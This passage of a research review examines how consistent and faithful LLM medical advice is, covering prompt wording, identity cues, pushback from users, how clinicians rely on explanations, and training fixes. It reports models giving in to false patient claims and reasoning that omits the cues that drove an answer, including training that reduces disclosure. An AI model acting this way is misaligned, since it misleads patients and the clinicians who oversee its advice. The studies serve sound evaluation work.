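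Each model chose among four treatments, scored 0 for the least intensive, 50 for each of the two middle options, and 100 for the most intensive. For sickle cell pain, the options were ketorolac, which is not an opioid, two moderate opioid doses, and a high opioid dose. All nine models tended to choose less intensive care when the notes were stigmatizing. A single stigmatizing sentence shifted the results, and more sentences shifted them further. Language expressing doubt had the largest effect on treatment, and the intensity of recommended care fell most for patients with fibromyalgia, which has no objective marker.

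Huang and colleagues also varied the patients' names, ages, genders and races, but these mattered far less than the tone of the notes. Some of their examples seem to change more than the wording, although they say nothing else changed. "Sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" became "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early", and a careful doctor could reasonably respond to the difference between "sometimes" and "frequently". The "is insisting" example is cleaner because the pain score stays the same. The scoring also treats more care as better, which isn't true for every patient.

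Notes like these reach a model without the patient knowing. If a triage nurse writes that the man with chest pressure "claims" it has not eased, he cannot correct the doubt that word implies.

### Patients who tell the story themselves

Medical exam cases are written like a clinician's notes, which is not how patients usually talk. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a Gemini model retell 1,000 MedQA cases in the voices of a clinician, a patient under financial strain, and a patient who talks in terms of family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters answered 63.5% of the questions correctly in the clinician's voice, 54.6% in the financially strained patient's and 53.1% in the other patient's. Every model did worse with both patient voices than with the clinician's, and the gap was no smaller for the larger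 models.

In one case, the clinical version has "no hallucinations", while the patient's version has "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease, a form of dementia, for the clinical version. For the patient's version, eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations. The models that chose it apparently treated the denial as a symptom.

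The retellings differ in more than voice. The patients' versions are over twice as long, often add details such as a home remedy, and give the age as a number only about half the time. To check whether these differences explained the result, Singh and colleagues looked at 106 questions where both patient versions gave the age and added at most one relevant detail. The gap was still 6.5 points. So voice probably matters for small models, but perhaps less than the full 9.6-point average suggests.

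### Stated race, sex and sexuality

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), the study with the best controls on identity, found that changing a patient's race or sex had almost no effect on the models' answers. It tested 17 models in 24 configurations in November 2026, using six cases written for the study and 50 from Q-Pain, a published set of pain cases. Each patient was Black, white, Hispanic or Asian and a man or a woman, and the prompt either stated this or implied it through a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose whether to offer an opioid.

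Changing the patient's identity altered answers only slightly more often than rerunning the same prompt, typically by half a percentage point. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Six differences were significant under a looser correction, all favouring Black patients. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain rating were demonstrably smaller than a quarter of a point.

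The opioid results are less conclusive. Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of up to about 16 points in some configurations, and several models offered an opioid to nearly everyone, which left little room for a gap. The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's identity. The same white man received the higher opioid dose in 6% of one model's responses and 93% of another's.

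*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) swapped patients' genders and names in emergency triage cases, and the urgency level changed in about 9% to 15% of pairs for four models and 43% to 45% for Nemotron-3-Super. But Young and Matthews cite an audit in which six models changed their clinical decision in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeat runs with no edit, so chance could account for much of the 9% to 15%.

The direction of the changes is more informative here than the flip rate. Nemotron's changes were nearly balanced, with slightly more under-triage of the male versions. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its answer far less often, but it under-triaged the female version about twice as often as the male one, and nearly three times as often among Hispanic patients. Random instability would not produce this imbalance. A hospital that compared only flip rates would be more concerned about Nemotron and would miss DeepSeek's bias.

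A result for one demographic cue may not hold for another. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) signalled the same groups through names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels. Young and Matthews report that, across its 14.8 million prompts, the resulting changes overlapped only partly. Their own finding therefore covers labels and names, but not patients who write in dialect.

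Sexuality and religion have been tested less. *Calibrated?* (2026) reports that adding a sentence about sexual orientation or religion to medical questions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. Some of these identities are statistically associated with particular conditions, which could medically justify a different answer but not a drop in accuracy.

Mentioning a user's identity can also change the rationale. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) found that stating that a user was LGBTQIA+ did not lead to refusals or negative treatment. But when a gay man asked why he could no longer laugh, the model suggested minority stress and social pressure, though nothing in his question supported either explanation. Comparing only recommendations would not reveal this, and a reader might not realise that one word had prompted the explanation.

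### Names in hiring

Hiring studies disagree in a similar way. Young and Matthews describe a study with more than 750,000 prompts, which found that models favoured names typical of white women. They also describe a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran, in which applications for jobs, loans and medical triage differed only by name. None of its 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and switching between rating and ranking the applicants affected the results about as much as changing the names did.

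When an applicant's identity affects a model's hiring decision, its stated reasons may not include it. In Matton and colleagues' test with nursing applicants, GPT-3.5's explanations never mentioned gender.

### "Does it work?" and "Does it not work?"

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, positive and negative versions of questions about treatments, such as "Is X safe for Y?" and "Is X dangerous for Y?" The models received the same clinical trial summaries with both versions. Another model then judged whether each reply described the relevant outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain compared with a placebo or standard treatment.

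A model's two conclusions agreed 76.2% of the time when it answered the same positive question twice, and 72.0% of the time when it answered one positive and one negative question. This 4.2-point framing effect is real but small compared with the disagreement between answers to the same question, which occurred in nearly one pair in four.

The average could still hide large shifts. With two possible answers, 4 points of excess disagreement would correspond to a typical shift of about 20 points in the probability of an answer. However, the baseline is incomplete because Yun and colleagues repeated only the positive questions. If models answer negative questions less consistently, some of the 4 points comes from that inconsistency rather than from framing.

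In some pairs, the two questions ask different things. A model could truthfully say yes when asked whether studies show that a treatment is good for a condition and yes when asked whether studies show that it is harmful, since both kinds of study may exist. Other pairs add a claim, such as a friend's report that the treatment worked or didn't. The cleanest pair is probably "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?", and this type of question showed the largest effect.

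Yun and colleagues found that replacing technical terms with plain ones made no significant difference to agreement. They simplified only the names of the treatment and the condition, and every model had the same trial summaries to rely on, which may be why this result seems to conflict with those on patients' voices.

### The order of the facts

Few of the tests isolate the effect of the order in which a patient mentions details, such as blood pressure first and chest pressure last. Alkaeed reports that changes in sentence structure lowered the performance of five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, more than changes in vocabulary did. GPT-3.5's rate of valid responses was 99.2% with the original prompts, 96.1% with new vocabulary and 94.2% with new structure.

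The figures are hard to use because Alkaeed defines them as the share of valid responses but later treats them as accuracy, and because they don't show how often a model changed its advice. The procedure for changing structure also replaces medical terms with related ones. In the paper's one worked example, a model changes its diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to pulmonary oedema after such a rewrite, but the replaced terms may be the cause rather than the reordering.

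There is better evidence that the order of answer options matters. Alkaeed cites a study in which reordering them lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 2 to 3 points, and in the triage experiments, shuffling the letters affected a small Gemma model much more. Patients rarely give a chatbot lettered options, so this matters more for interpreting benchmark results than for using the advice.

### Pressure after the model has answered

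Patients argue with chatbots. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials with five open models and 500 medical questions. For each question they prepared a plausible false claim, which the user either included in the first message or raised after the model had answered correctly.

The models gave in to 2.5% of the claims made at the start and 7.0% of those made afterwards. The comparison probably understates the difference, because the second figure leaves out questions that the model could not answer correctly in the first place. Fabricated support had opposite effects at the two points:

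| Support for the false claim | Gave in, claim in first message | Gave in, claim after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 8.7% |
| One invented article | 2.5% | 6.6% |
| Invented guidelines and expert consensus | 3.1% | 5.7% |

Once a model has answered, flat disagreement is more likely to change its recommendation than disagreement backed by a fake citation. Ping and colleagues found that reasoning traces contained closer scrutiny of fabricated evidence when it came after an answer, which may explain the difference. Qwen2.5-72B was an exception, changing its recommendation most often in response to a single invented article.

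Users who said they were physicians succeeded 9.0% of the time after an answer, compared with 5.1% for laypeople. Success rates varied more between models, from 0.4% for gpt-oss-120b to 14.1% for a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The gpt-oss-120b figure deserves some caution because that model also judged all the trials, though its labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 480.

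Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) applied more pressure in *The Patient Is Always Right?*. A simulated patient described one of 1,391 cases, then insisted on a particular wrong diagnosis for three more messages without adding medical facts. After each message, the model listed its five most likely diagnoses. When the patient's diagnosis was a close alternative to the correct one, the nine models adopted it as their leading diagnosis in 32.1% of conversations on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%.

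Some patients insisted they had a disease that the team had invented. Gemma 3 27B accepted the claim half the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 2.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 never. Even so, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 24% of these conversations, usually to something other than the invented disease.

A patient who expressed doubt without naming a disease changed the model's leading diagnosis more often than most patients who named one. So asking "Are you sure?" is a poor way to check a model's advice. The model may change its answer because the user sounded unconvinced, and the user could easily mistake the change for a correction.

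### When a changed answer does harm

A change in the leading diagnosis is not always for the worse. About 60% of the cases in Manoranjan and colleagues' study came from a collection on which o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, named the right diagnosis only 51% of the time, so some of the changes will have replaced a wrong diagnosis with another wrong one or with the right one. Others may have swapped two diagnoses that call for the same next step. Adopting the patient's wrong diagnosis is a clearer failure, although the harm depends on what the model tells the patient to do.

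Huang and colleagues built this distinction into their scoring. The two middle treatments are meant to be equally good, so both score 50, and only a move towards more or less care changes the score. But their significance test compares how often the models chose each of the four options, so it can also detect harmless moves between the middle two, which makes the fall in the score better evidence of harm.

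Most of the changes that relatives' remarks caused in ChatGPT Health's advice were also between two levels of urgency that physicians accepted. In the swallowing case, however, the physicians wanted the patient seen under both wordings, and four models withdrew that advice. The stomach-pain case falls between these in seriousness, because an unneeded test costs money, takes time and may turn up something that leads to further tests, but does less harm than missing a blocked throat.

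### Whether newer models are steadier

The clearest improvement is in how models respond to stated identity. GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients of different races and genders significantly differently in the Q-Pain cases, but the newer models that Young and Matthews tested on the same cases showed no such pattern. The two studies used different prompts, and GPT-3 predates the training that makes current models follow instructions, so the comparison shows a change since about 2021, not a trend among recent releases. In emergency triage, Gemini 3 Flash changed its answer after a gender swap about as often as the older and smaller GPT-4.1 Nano.

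There is no sign that models have stopped being sensitive to tone. All nine models in Huang and colleagues' study recommended less intensive care when given stigmatizing notes, including those released in 2026. It is unknown whether they are less sensitive than GPT-4o, because the two studies of tone had no model in common and measured different things.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna resisted the patient's wrong diagnosis better than the nine-model average, but most of the other models were much smaller, so size as well as age may explain the difference. GPT-5.6 Luna still changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations where the patient insisted on a close alternative.

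## How clinicians and patients use the explanations

The harm from an unfaithful explanation depends on how the reader responds to it. A doctor may give up a correct diagnosis if the reasons seem convincing, but can ignore the advice if he or she notices that the reasons don't fit the patient.

### Telling a faithful explanation from a plausible one

A doctor can judge whether the reasons in a reply are medically sound, but not whether the model based its advice on them. Most readers also see only the reply, which tends to mention cues in the prompt less often than the reasoning trace does.

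Reading a model's reasoning trace may not help people much in working out which steps influenced others. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for simple maths problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later one. Eighty people with university degrees then picked, from four earlier sentences, the one whose deletion they thought had changed the later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When at least half of them agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

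The standard for a correct answer was odd, though. In the paper's example, a man runs 60-metre sprints and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model began planning what to calculate. A reader would naturally pick the earlier sentence that gives the distance, but deleting that one made no difference, presumably because the question still stated the distance. The same redundancy weakens deletion tests on medical cases. So the experiment shows that people can't foresee how a model will continue its text, which is not quite the same as misjudging what decided its answer. Readers in Tutek and colleagues' study also did poorly when they judged how far each step supported the answer.

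### What laypeople trust

Afolabi and colleagues compared how doctors and laypeople judge the same advice. They took 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for help, and had three models each write a short reply to every question. Five doctors and ten laypeople rated all 90 replies from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written each one.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
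|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Correlation of lay trust with physicians' accuracy rating | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Correlation of lay trust with physicians' logic rating | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

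The laypeople trusted all three models about equally, while the physicians saw clear differences between them. Laypeople trusted GPT-5's replies more when the physicians found them more logical, but their trust was unrelated to how accurate the physicians found them. Laypeople also tended to find GPT-5's more accurate replies harder to understand (correlation −0.37).

The raters often disagreed among themselves, which lowered the correlations. The reliability of the average rating was 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the laypeople. Even if the two groups had the same underlying opinions, their ratings would correlate at only about √(0.49 × 0.50), or 0.49. Compared with that maximum, lay trust tracked accuracy about as well as it could for Gemini and hardly at all for GPT-5. But each correlation is based on 30 replies, so the true value for GPT-5 could easily be 0.3.

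Afolabi and colleagues had physicians rate replies for logic, accuracy, completeness, urgency and harm. The paper describes these ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but the physicians had no way of knowing what had produced a reply. The experiment therefore bears on whether laypeople can recognise good medical advice. The laypeople were about 25 on average, and none had to act on what they read.

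### Radiologists with and without reasons

The best test of whether explanations improve decisions is a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group of 24 had no AI help, and the other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between each of these three groups and the group without help.

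| What the radiologists saw | Radiologists | GPT-4's diagnosis correct | Change in accuracy (95% interval) | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 30 | 65% (top choice) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning and a diagnosis | 23 | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

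Where the last column gives a range, the rate depended on whether the accompanying explanation was medically correct.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 7.2 points higher than those who saw a bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. The last column supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation.

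Some of the benefit came from better advice. GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step than when it gave a bare diagnosis. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it was no longer significant when the team kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. In those cases, accuracy was 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 90% with a bare diagnosis and 96% with the list. These percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight cases, and scores that high left little room for any format to help. The reasoning probably did some good, but the trial is weak evidence that it protects against wrong advice.

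The result for the ranked list is more worrying. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop looking for others. However, the wrong diagnoses were not all for the same cases, and some mistakes may have been more tempting than others. The radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital could not have used their impressions to decide which one to buy.

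Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, tested the effect of a model's diagnoses separately from the effect of its reasoning. Twenty-eight physicians at a Chinese hospital each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. They answered first unaided, then after seeing ChatGPT-o1's ten most likely diagnoses, and again after reading its reasoning. The list significantly improved their answers, mostly among those who were not blood specialists, and the reasoning added no significant gain. The list had already given most of the available help by then, so the reasoning might do more for a doctor who sees it from the start.

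When the correct diagnosis was missing from the list, the physicians' answers usually stayed the same or got worse, and reading the reasoning did not change this. The published odds ratios of 46 and 54 are for any failure to improve, so they don't measure how much harm the list did. A physician who starts with the wrong diagnosis and gets a list without the right one will usually fail to improve, even if the list does no harm. The estimates are also imprecise, with confidence intervals running from about 6 to nearly 7,000.

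### When the evidence seems to support a wrong answer

Some medical tools show source passages instead of a written argument. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built one for dermatology using the open model Llama 4 Scout. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the model's choice and the passages it had cited, judged whether each passage supported that choice, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

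What they did when they and the model disagreed depended heavily on the citations:

| | Found a supporting citation | Found none |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Fifteen of 23 physicians gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The cited passage in such a case might discuss the right disease or drug but lack the fact needed to answer the question.

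But it was reasonable to trust the citations, which were useful on average and misled physicians in only a few cases. The model was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements in the first column, so a physician who always switched to its answer would have corrected far more errors than they introduced. Physicians were arguably too sceptical when they found no support, since the model was right in 50 of those 75 disagreements.

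The trial also does not prove that the citations caused the switching. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, and those who already doubted their own answers may have been more likely both to see support in the passages and to switch. No group saw the model's answers without citations, and the figures on resisting wrong advice come from only 48 decisions.

Other evidence suggests that explanations do not reliably protect against bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Training does not seem to be enough either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given advice with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned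 less accurately than those given advice without the errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps in tasks where checking its output takes much less work than doing the task. A radiologist can check a flagged spot on a mammogram by looking at it, but checking a written diagnosis takes nearly as much work as making one. Consistent with this, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. If the hypothesis is right, "your pressure has not eased with rest" is a more useful reason than "your overall picture suggests a cardiac cause", because the patient can check it immediately. None of these trials compared reasons that differed in how easily they could be checked.

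### The public and the chatbot

Patients have less medical knowledge than clinicians to check advice against, and they also decide what information to give the model. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Ranji describes the design in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*. Adults read common medical scenarios and decided whether and how to seek care, such as by going to an emergency room or making an appointment with their own doctor. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either a language model or other resources they would normally use.

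In one trial, language models gave accurate diagnoses and triage advice when they received the scenarios directly, but they were much less accurate when participants supplied the information. People with a chatbot did no better than people without one, according to Hi-News.ru's *Почему ИИ не подскажет вам правильный диагноз, хотя знает больше врачей* (2026), a Russian popular-science report on the trial.

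Hi-News.ru attributes the problem to how people talk to the models. Ranji attributes it both to participants, who left out information and misread the replies, and to the models, which gave too much weight to single terms and answered similar symptoms inconsistently. The models' faults are the same prompt-sensitivity that researchers find when they reword cases themselves.

A real user's message differs from a test case in both wording and content. The man with chest pressure might type "chest feels tight after carrying shopping, is that normal?" He has left out that the pressure has lasted 40 minutes, that rest did not help and that he takes blood pressure tablets, and "is that normal?" invites reassurance. If the model tells him to rest, the cause may be the missing facts, the casual tone or both. A tester could first add the missing facts in the man's own style to see whether they change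 the advice. Rewriting that fuller message as a clinician's note would then show the effect of style.

How the patient reads the reply also matters. Suppose a man who has had chest pressure for 40 minutes is told by the model that this is probably a strained muscle, but that he should call an ambulance if the pressure lasts more than 15 minutes. The advice is safe for him if he reads the whole sentence. A test that scores only the model's text would miss the risk that he stops at "strained muscle".

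Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model's abilities. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure the reason for this gap, but the physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

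### Faithfulness and reliance in the same trial

None of these trials measured both whether the explanations were faithful and how people relied on them. Afolabi and colleagues came closest, testing faithfulness and collecting human ratings for the same three models. But the tests used exam questions, the ratings used Reddit posts, and the raters made no decisions. Spitzer and colleagues recorded whether each explanation was medically correct, and Chanda and colleagues recorded whether the physicians thought each passage supported the answer. The dermatology model was told to list the passages it had used, but nobody deleted a passage to see whether the answer changed.

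We therefore do not know whether faithful explanations lead to better decisions than unfaithful ones that sound equally good. Any benefit may appear only over time, as a doctor learns which of the model's recommendations to doubt, and these experiments were too short to show that. Yu and colleagues told physicians the true diagnosis after each case, but each physician saw only five. Chanda and colleagues never told their physicians which answers were right.

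Chanda and colleagues propose a trial that pairs right and wrong answers with sources that support them, contradict them or only match the topic, alongside answers with no sources. A similar trial could use planted cues to test faithfulness. Suppose testers have confirmed that a model recommends a routine appointment for the man with chest pressure only because a referral letter suggests muscle strain. They could collect one reply that cites the letter as a reason and one that leaves it out, then show each to a different group of doctors. If more doctors overrule the advice when the reply mentions the letter, disclosure protects patients. Legal requirements that users can review the basis of advice would be much less useful if both groups overruled it equally often.

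## Training and prompting methods that aim to improve both properties

Most methods target either stable advice or faithful explanations, and improving one can make the other worse.

### Training a model to ignore irrelevant text

Consistency training teaches a model to answer a question the same way with and without an irrelevant addition, such as the user's own guess. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used these steps:

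1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Add the irrelevant text to the question.
3. Train the model to give the recorded answer to the longer version.

They tested the result on general-knowledge questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer.

| Model | Avoided the suggestion, before training | After | Accuracy with no suggestion, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 74% | 66% | 66% |
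| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 80% | 81% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 89% | 90% | 89% |

Training removed roughly a quarter to a third of each model's failures with little loss of accuracy. But every suggestion in the test was wrong, and Irpan and colleagues warn that a model may learn to ignore too much.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) checked this in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* by suggesting correct answers as well as wrong ones. They trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with four kinds of consistency training. On questions that a model got wrong without a suggestion, training reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones.

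A model that ignores the referring doctor's diagnosis may suit a clinician who wants an independent second opinion, but not a patient who relies on the model alone.

The effect of the training also depended on where the suggestion appeared. Gupta and colleagues always put it before the question during training. Every method removed at least 80% of the models' tendency to follow the suggestion when it was in the same place in the test, but two of the four methods removed only 14% to 28% when it came after the answer options. A model trained this way might ignore "my wife thinks it's nothing" at the start of a message but follow it at the end.

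Consistency training cannot correct an answer that was already wrong, because the model supplies its own training targets. It can even make existing flaws worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Gupta and colleagues report that models that already tended to agree with users did so even more after this training.

*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) describes a training method in which half of the suggestions are correct, so that the model doesn't learn that suggestions are always wrong. The method rewards the model for answering correctly. A model trained only on wrong suggestions resisted them but did worse when a suggestion was right. Training on the balanced mixture also made the model more robust on MedQA questions, which were not in the training data. However, the method requires correct answers, and getting them for real triage messages would mean paying clinicians.

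### Fewer errors but less disclosure

In ordinary consistency training, the model learns to reproduce a whole response that it wrote without seeing the cue. That response never mentions the cue, so the training discourages the model from mentioning the cue as well as from being influenced by it.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that, after training, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b were less likely to follow the kind of cue used in training. But when their answers still switched to the cued option, their responses mentioned the cue much less often than before. A reader would therefore see fewer of these errors but get less warning of those that remained.

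Their alternative, rate matching, rewards only the answer. For each question, the model writes 128 responses with the cue and 128 without it. Each response to the cued version then earns:

Reward = −(p − p_ref)(T − p)

Here p is the share of responses that give the cued answer when the cue is present, p_ref is the share when it is absent, and T is 1 if this response gives the cued answer and 0 if not. If the shares are 40% and 5%, a response that gives the cued answer gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response gets 0.14. Mentioning the cue does not affect the reward.

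For kinds of cue not used in training, rate matching reduced cue following at least as much as ordinary consistency training did, and disclosure did not fall significantly. But disclosure fell for gpt-oss-20b on the cue used in training.

Chance could explain part of the drop in disclosure under ordinary training. Random switches to the cued option need no disclosure, and they make up a larger share of all switches to that option once a model follows cues less often. But on the new kinds of cue, both methods reduced Llama's cue following equally and only ordinary training reduced its disclosure, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Imran and colleagues suggest adding a reward for disclosure to rate matching to target both properties, but they did not test it.

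### Rewording questions about chest X-rays

In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) trained MedGemma-4B to give the same answer to reworded questions about chest X-rays. For one image, the original model answered yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" and no to the equivalent question "Is pleural fluid present?"

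They first rewarded agreement alone. The model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, so it agreed with itself perfectly and was no more accurate than chance. They then added a term for accuracy:

Loss = ½ [ D_KL(p ‖ p′) + D_KL(p′ ‖ p) ] − λ [ ln p(y) + ln p′(y) ]

Here p and p′ are the yes/no probabilities for the original and reworded questions, y is the correct answer, and λ sets the weight on accuracy. Training minimizes the loss. For a model that always answers "Yes", the first term is zero, but the second is large whenever the correct answer is "No".

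With this loss, the flip rate on 158 questions fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy also fell, from 84.2% to 82.3%, which could be due to chance. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose by three points.

A model with a low flip rate can still be very inaccurate on new patients. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, tested a version of MedGemma-4B with adjustments to all 34 layers instead of five. It had the lowest flip rate of any model on the American X-rays (3.3%), but its accuracy on the Spanish ones was 40%, compared with 59% for the original model and 50% for random guessing.

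A model's answers can also be stable because they depend little on the image. On one set of questions, MedGemma-27B flipped its answer about half as often as MedGemma-4B (9.4% against 18.2%), but it gave the same answer to a blank grey image 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the smaller model. Text-only models have a similar problem. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found that Gemma 2 could give the same wrong answer to a clinical question under every wording of the prompt.

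### Combining answers from several versions

A hospital that cannot train a commercial model can ask it about several versions of the same case and combine the answers. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) does this for maths. It scores the steps of solutions under four wordings of the prompt and averages the scores to reduce the effect of any one wording.

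For triage, the simplest rule is to take the most common recommendation across wordings. Suppose each wording of the chest-pressure message has an independent 80% chance of getting "emergency". The majority of five wordings will be "emergency" 94% of the time. But if each wording has only a 40% chance, the majority will be "emergency" just 32% of the time, so voting makes the wrong advice more common.

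Averaging levels of urgency can produce advice that no version received. The four-letter scale from the ChatGPT Health study can be numbered from 1 for A to 4 for D. If three versions get D (go to the emergency department now) and two get A (monitor at home), the average is 2.8, which rounds to C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours).

Even when the vote gives the right advice, it hides disagreement that a clinician should see. The output is "call an ambulance" whether the vote is 3–2 or 5–0. A 3–2 split shows that the recommendation depends on wording, which is a reason to examine the patient or ask another question before relying on it. The system should therefore show the count and the minority advice. It could also act on the most urgent answer, but this would send more people to hospital unnecessarily.

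Voting also complicates the rationale. If the system displays the reasons from one winning version, they may explain that version's answer but not the vote that produced the final recommendation. To give a complete account, the system would also have to report that two of the five versions led to different advice.

### Training a model to disclose what influenced it

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded models for mentioning an added detail if it changed their answer and leaving it out if it didn't. In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model says that Jordan wants to be helpful. When the team adds the word "secretly", the model might instead say that Jordan wants to take credit. Its explanation would then earn the reward by mentioning "secretly".

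The score is the correlation between whether a detail changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. For inserted words, the score rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. The details changed the answer in half the test cases. If the explanations also mentioned them half the time, a score of 0.54 would mean that about 77% of explanations correctly mentioned a detail that changed the answer or omitted one that didn't.

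When the added detail was someone's opinion about the answer, the published scores are higher, at 0.66 and 0.61, but the paper gives the same figures for a different task, in which the models said yes or no to whether the opinion had mattered, so one pair may be a copying error. Cheah and colleagues determined which details mattered before training and did not measure how much the models' decisions changed afterwards. Some of the trained models' explanations may therefore describe what influenced the models before training.

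Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead rewarded reasoning that helps a reader predict the model's behaviour:

1. The model answers a question that contains a cue and writes out its reasoning.
2. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first would answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites the reasoning to state how the cue affected the answer.
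4. Training makes reasoning that led to a correct prediction more likely and reasoning that misled the reader less likely.

The method aims to expose the influence of a user's opinion on the model's answer, not to remove it. In one test, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and adds "I think the answer is no". Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed and argued that the offence was minor. After training, it still answered no, but wrote in its reasoning that the act was inconsiderate and that it was deferring to the user's opinion.

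On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the second model could identify 87% of cue-driven answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Gains on legal exam questions were also large.

The improvement carried over to medical questions. After Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-20b on general-knowledge questions, its score on MedQA rose from 0.25 to 0.72. The score is the geometric mean of the share of cue-driven answers that the reader identifies and the share of unaffected answers that the reader correctly leaves alone. If false alarms were rare, the reader identified about 6% of the cue-driven answers before training and about 52% after.

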